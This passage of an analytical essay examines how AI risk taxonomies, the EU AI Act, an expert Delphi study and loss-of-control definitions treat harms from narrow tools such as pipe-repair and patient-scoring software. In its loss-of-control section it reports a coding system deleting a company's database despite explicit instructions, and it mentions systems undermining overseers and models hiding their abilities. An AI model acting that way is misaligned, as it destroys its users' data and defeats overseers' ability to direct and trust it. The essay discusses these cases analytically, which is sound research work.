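The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so for now the companies behind chatbots have more duties under the Act than a company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

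### Which entity made the mistake?

The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain, has no rule excluding narrow tools. It classifies risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment, and these questions apply to any program. Under its definition, an outcome is intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, so a company that foresees a harm and accepts it would count as causing it intentionally.

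For the pipe program, two of these answers are easy. Nobody expected the flood, so it was unintentional, and it happened after deployment. But people can describe the cause of the same flood in several ways:

| Description | Entity |
|---|---|
| The program overlooked an old pipe | AI |
| The company used recorded repairs as a stand-in for leaks | Human |
| The engineer relied on a list that left the pipe out | Other |

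Slattery and colleagues attribute a risk to AI if it results from "a decision or action made by an AI system". Their "Other" category includes harms that arise from humans and AI interacting. The definition on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* doesn't mention interaction, so a reader using only that page would have less reason to choose "Other".

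"Human" is the best answer for both the pipe program and the health-care score, because in each case people chose the score and the program could not have chosen a different one. The taxonomy allows that answer but doesn't require it.

Slattery and colleagues attribute 42 percent of the risks to AI and 38 percent to humans (37 percent elsewhere in the paper). In an earlier version, according to the business school MIT Sloan, the shares were 51 percent for AI and 34 percent for humans. The researchers coded each risk as its original authors had presented it, so a writer who blamed "the algorithm" added to AI's share. The figures therefore don't measure how often machines are to blame for harm, and the shares may have changed only because the newer documents use different language.

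Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from AI with technical standards. For the health-care score, the choice would depend on how the original author happened to word the risk. If the author had blamed the algorithm, a regulator might set an accuracy standard, which the score would meet. The researchers acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, and that many "AI risks" require people to act during design or governance. They haven't yet tested whether outside users would classify new risks consistently.

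The repository also sorts risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. These categories suit some narrow tools better than the causal questions do. The health-care score fits "unequal performance across groups", which covers unequal outcomes caused by design decisions. The flash crash nearly fits "multi-agent risks", which includes cascading failures, if simple trading programs count as agents. Only 7 percent of the frameworks in the repository discuss multi-agent risks.

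Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about a single sector, location or category of risk from the repository. That kept the project manageable, but much of the detailed work on narrow tools is about one sector, such as hospitals or stock markets. In addition, 27 of the 74 included documents don't define which type of AI they cover. The repository can include harms from narrow tools, but its sources often don't discuss those tools specifically.

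### What 272 experts ranked highest

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the 24 subdomains to ask which risks matter most. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each subdomain they knew well, participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

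If organizations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts expected the most severe harm from these five:

| Subdomain | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

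The experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five remained above 10 percent, including environmental harm and unemployment.

These estimates warrant caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study also can't show how much of the danger comes from narrow tools, because the experts rated risks by subject, and a subject such as discrimination covers harms from both chatbots and simple scores.

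Gradual harms were probably harder to rate. Saeri and colleagues suggest that participants could more easily picture an attack reaching a given severity than a slow social change doing so. In a related mismatch, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named their top concerns but 20th by severity. The money scale also had a gap, because "severe" losses ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion. At the White House's estimate of $3.8 billion a year, coordinated rents would cost tenants $19 billion in five years, which falls in that gap.

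The experts held general-purpose developers and governments most responsible for addressing nearly every risk. They rated developers of specialized AI separately, which is helpful for narrow tools because a high rating for general-purpose developers doesn't help anyone fix a hospital's patient score when no such developer was involved.

Diffuse harm is even harder to capture in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate reported incidents on 13 kinds of harm. Its makers warn that it rates incidents one at a time and so misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. If the pipe program flooded 500 streets over ten years, the tracker might show 500 minor incidents, or none if nobody connected the floods to the software. The patient score might never have been reported as an incident, because the harm was visible only in a comparison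 of thousands of patients.

### What "loss of control" covers

Loss of control seems the least applicable to narrow tools of the risks in these schemes, but its definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues define it as general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They concentrate on "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers. In "passive" loss of control, people gradually rely on AI so much that they stop exercising control. A narrow tool can contribute to the passive kind, as the pipe program would if the engineers forgot how to plan repairs without it.

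The European Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that this could include events that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. That incident might count under the Code, but not under the Safety Report's definition, because people easily regained control.

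A US bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader in one respect, because its definition refers to any "artificial intelligence system". One criterion is that the system operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. A trading program that sold ten times as much as its owners wanted could meet this criterion, even if it had no general ability and no goals of its own.

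Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of them detailed enough to estimate an economic cost. They propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They also argue that a malfunction could trigger loss of control even if an AI system's goals were perfectly aligned with people's, though the systems they have in mind are highly advanced.

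*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "loss of control" to any control system with an AI component. It borrows a method from safety engineering that treats an organization as a loop in which a controller issues commands, something carries them out, and sensors report the results. People have lost control when the whole system goes outside its safe limits.

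This describes the water company well. The engineer is the controller, the crew carries out the commands, and the repair records act as the sensor. Residents don't report some leaks, so the engineer has a false picture of the network and never sends the crew to the old pipe. In the method's terms, the controller has failed to provide a necessary action. The company lost control of the leaks while keeping control of the software, which it could switch off at any moment.

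Barrett and colleagues stress that a loss can happen even if every component behaves as intended, a case that the category of malfunctions handles badly. Their detailed analysis covers only a simple arrangement in which people supervise a process that contains AI. It leaves out systems with several AI agents or no single controller, so it would need more work before anyone could apply it to the flash crash.

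The broader meaning of "loss of control" can confuse people. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions encourage false alarms over minor events, and a minister who hears that a water company has "lost control of AI" may picture something much worse than water in the street. Speakers can avoid this confusion by saying whether control was lost over the model or over the process it was supposed to help manage.

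### Whether to keep the scope narrow

A group that studies every kind of AI risk may study none of them well, since someone who knows how to test whether a language model is hiding its abilities may know nothing about hospital billing. Saeri and colleagues say that finer categories would have asked too much of their participants. A stronger argument for a narrow scope is that authorities can already act against some harms from narrow tools under existing law, without a taxonomy of AI risk. American prosecutors used the law on spoofing against Navinder Singh Sarao, and the Department of Justice used antitrust law against RealPage.

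But laws for one sector don't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Academic researchers found the flaw in the patient score, and New York officials wrote to UnitedHealth only afterwards. A sector regulator also isn't well placed to see that the same mistake recurs in other sectors. The water company, the hospitals and the social media platforms all chose a convenient measure that differed from what people cared about. A water regulator who knew about the hospitals might think to check which leaks go unreported.

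Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a similar division between AI ethics, which has long studied injustice and present harms, and AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate dangers from advanced systems. They think separate agendas can preserve different ways of thinking and prevent some unproductive arguments. But problems that belong to both fields can be neglected, and each field may duplicate the other's work.

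In a language model's classification of 3,555 papers, 95.4 percent didn't engage substantively with the other field or the tensions between the two. A paper on a technical problem often has no reason to mention another field, but the figure does suggest that few people are studying where the two fields meet, which is where a narrow tool with large effects is likely to be.

A narrow scope does less damage if the writers say who is responsible for the risks they leave out. Bengio and colleagues point to the United Nations panel for fairness and privacy, but they name no one for trading programs or rent software. A government that relied on their report would have to find out for itself which of its agencies, if any, monitors those tools.
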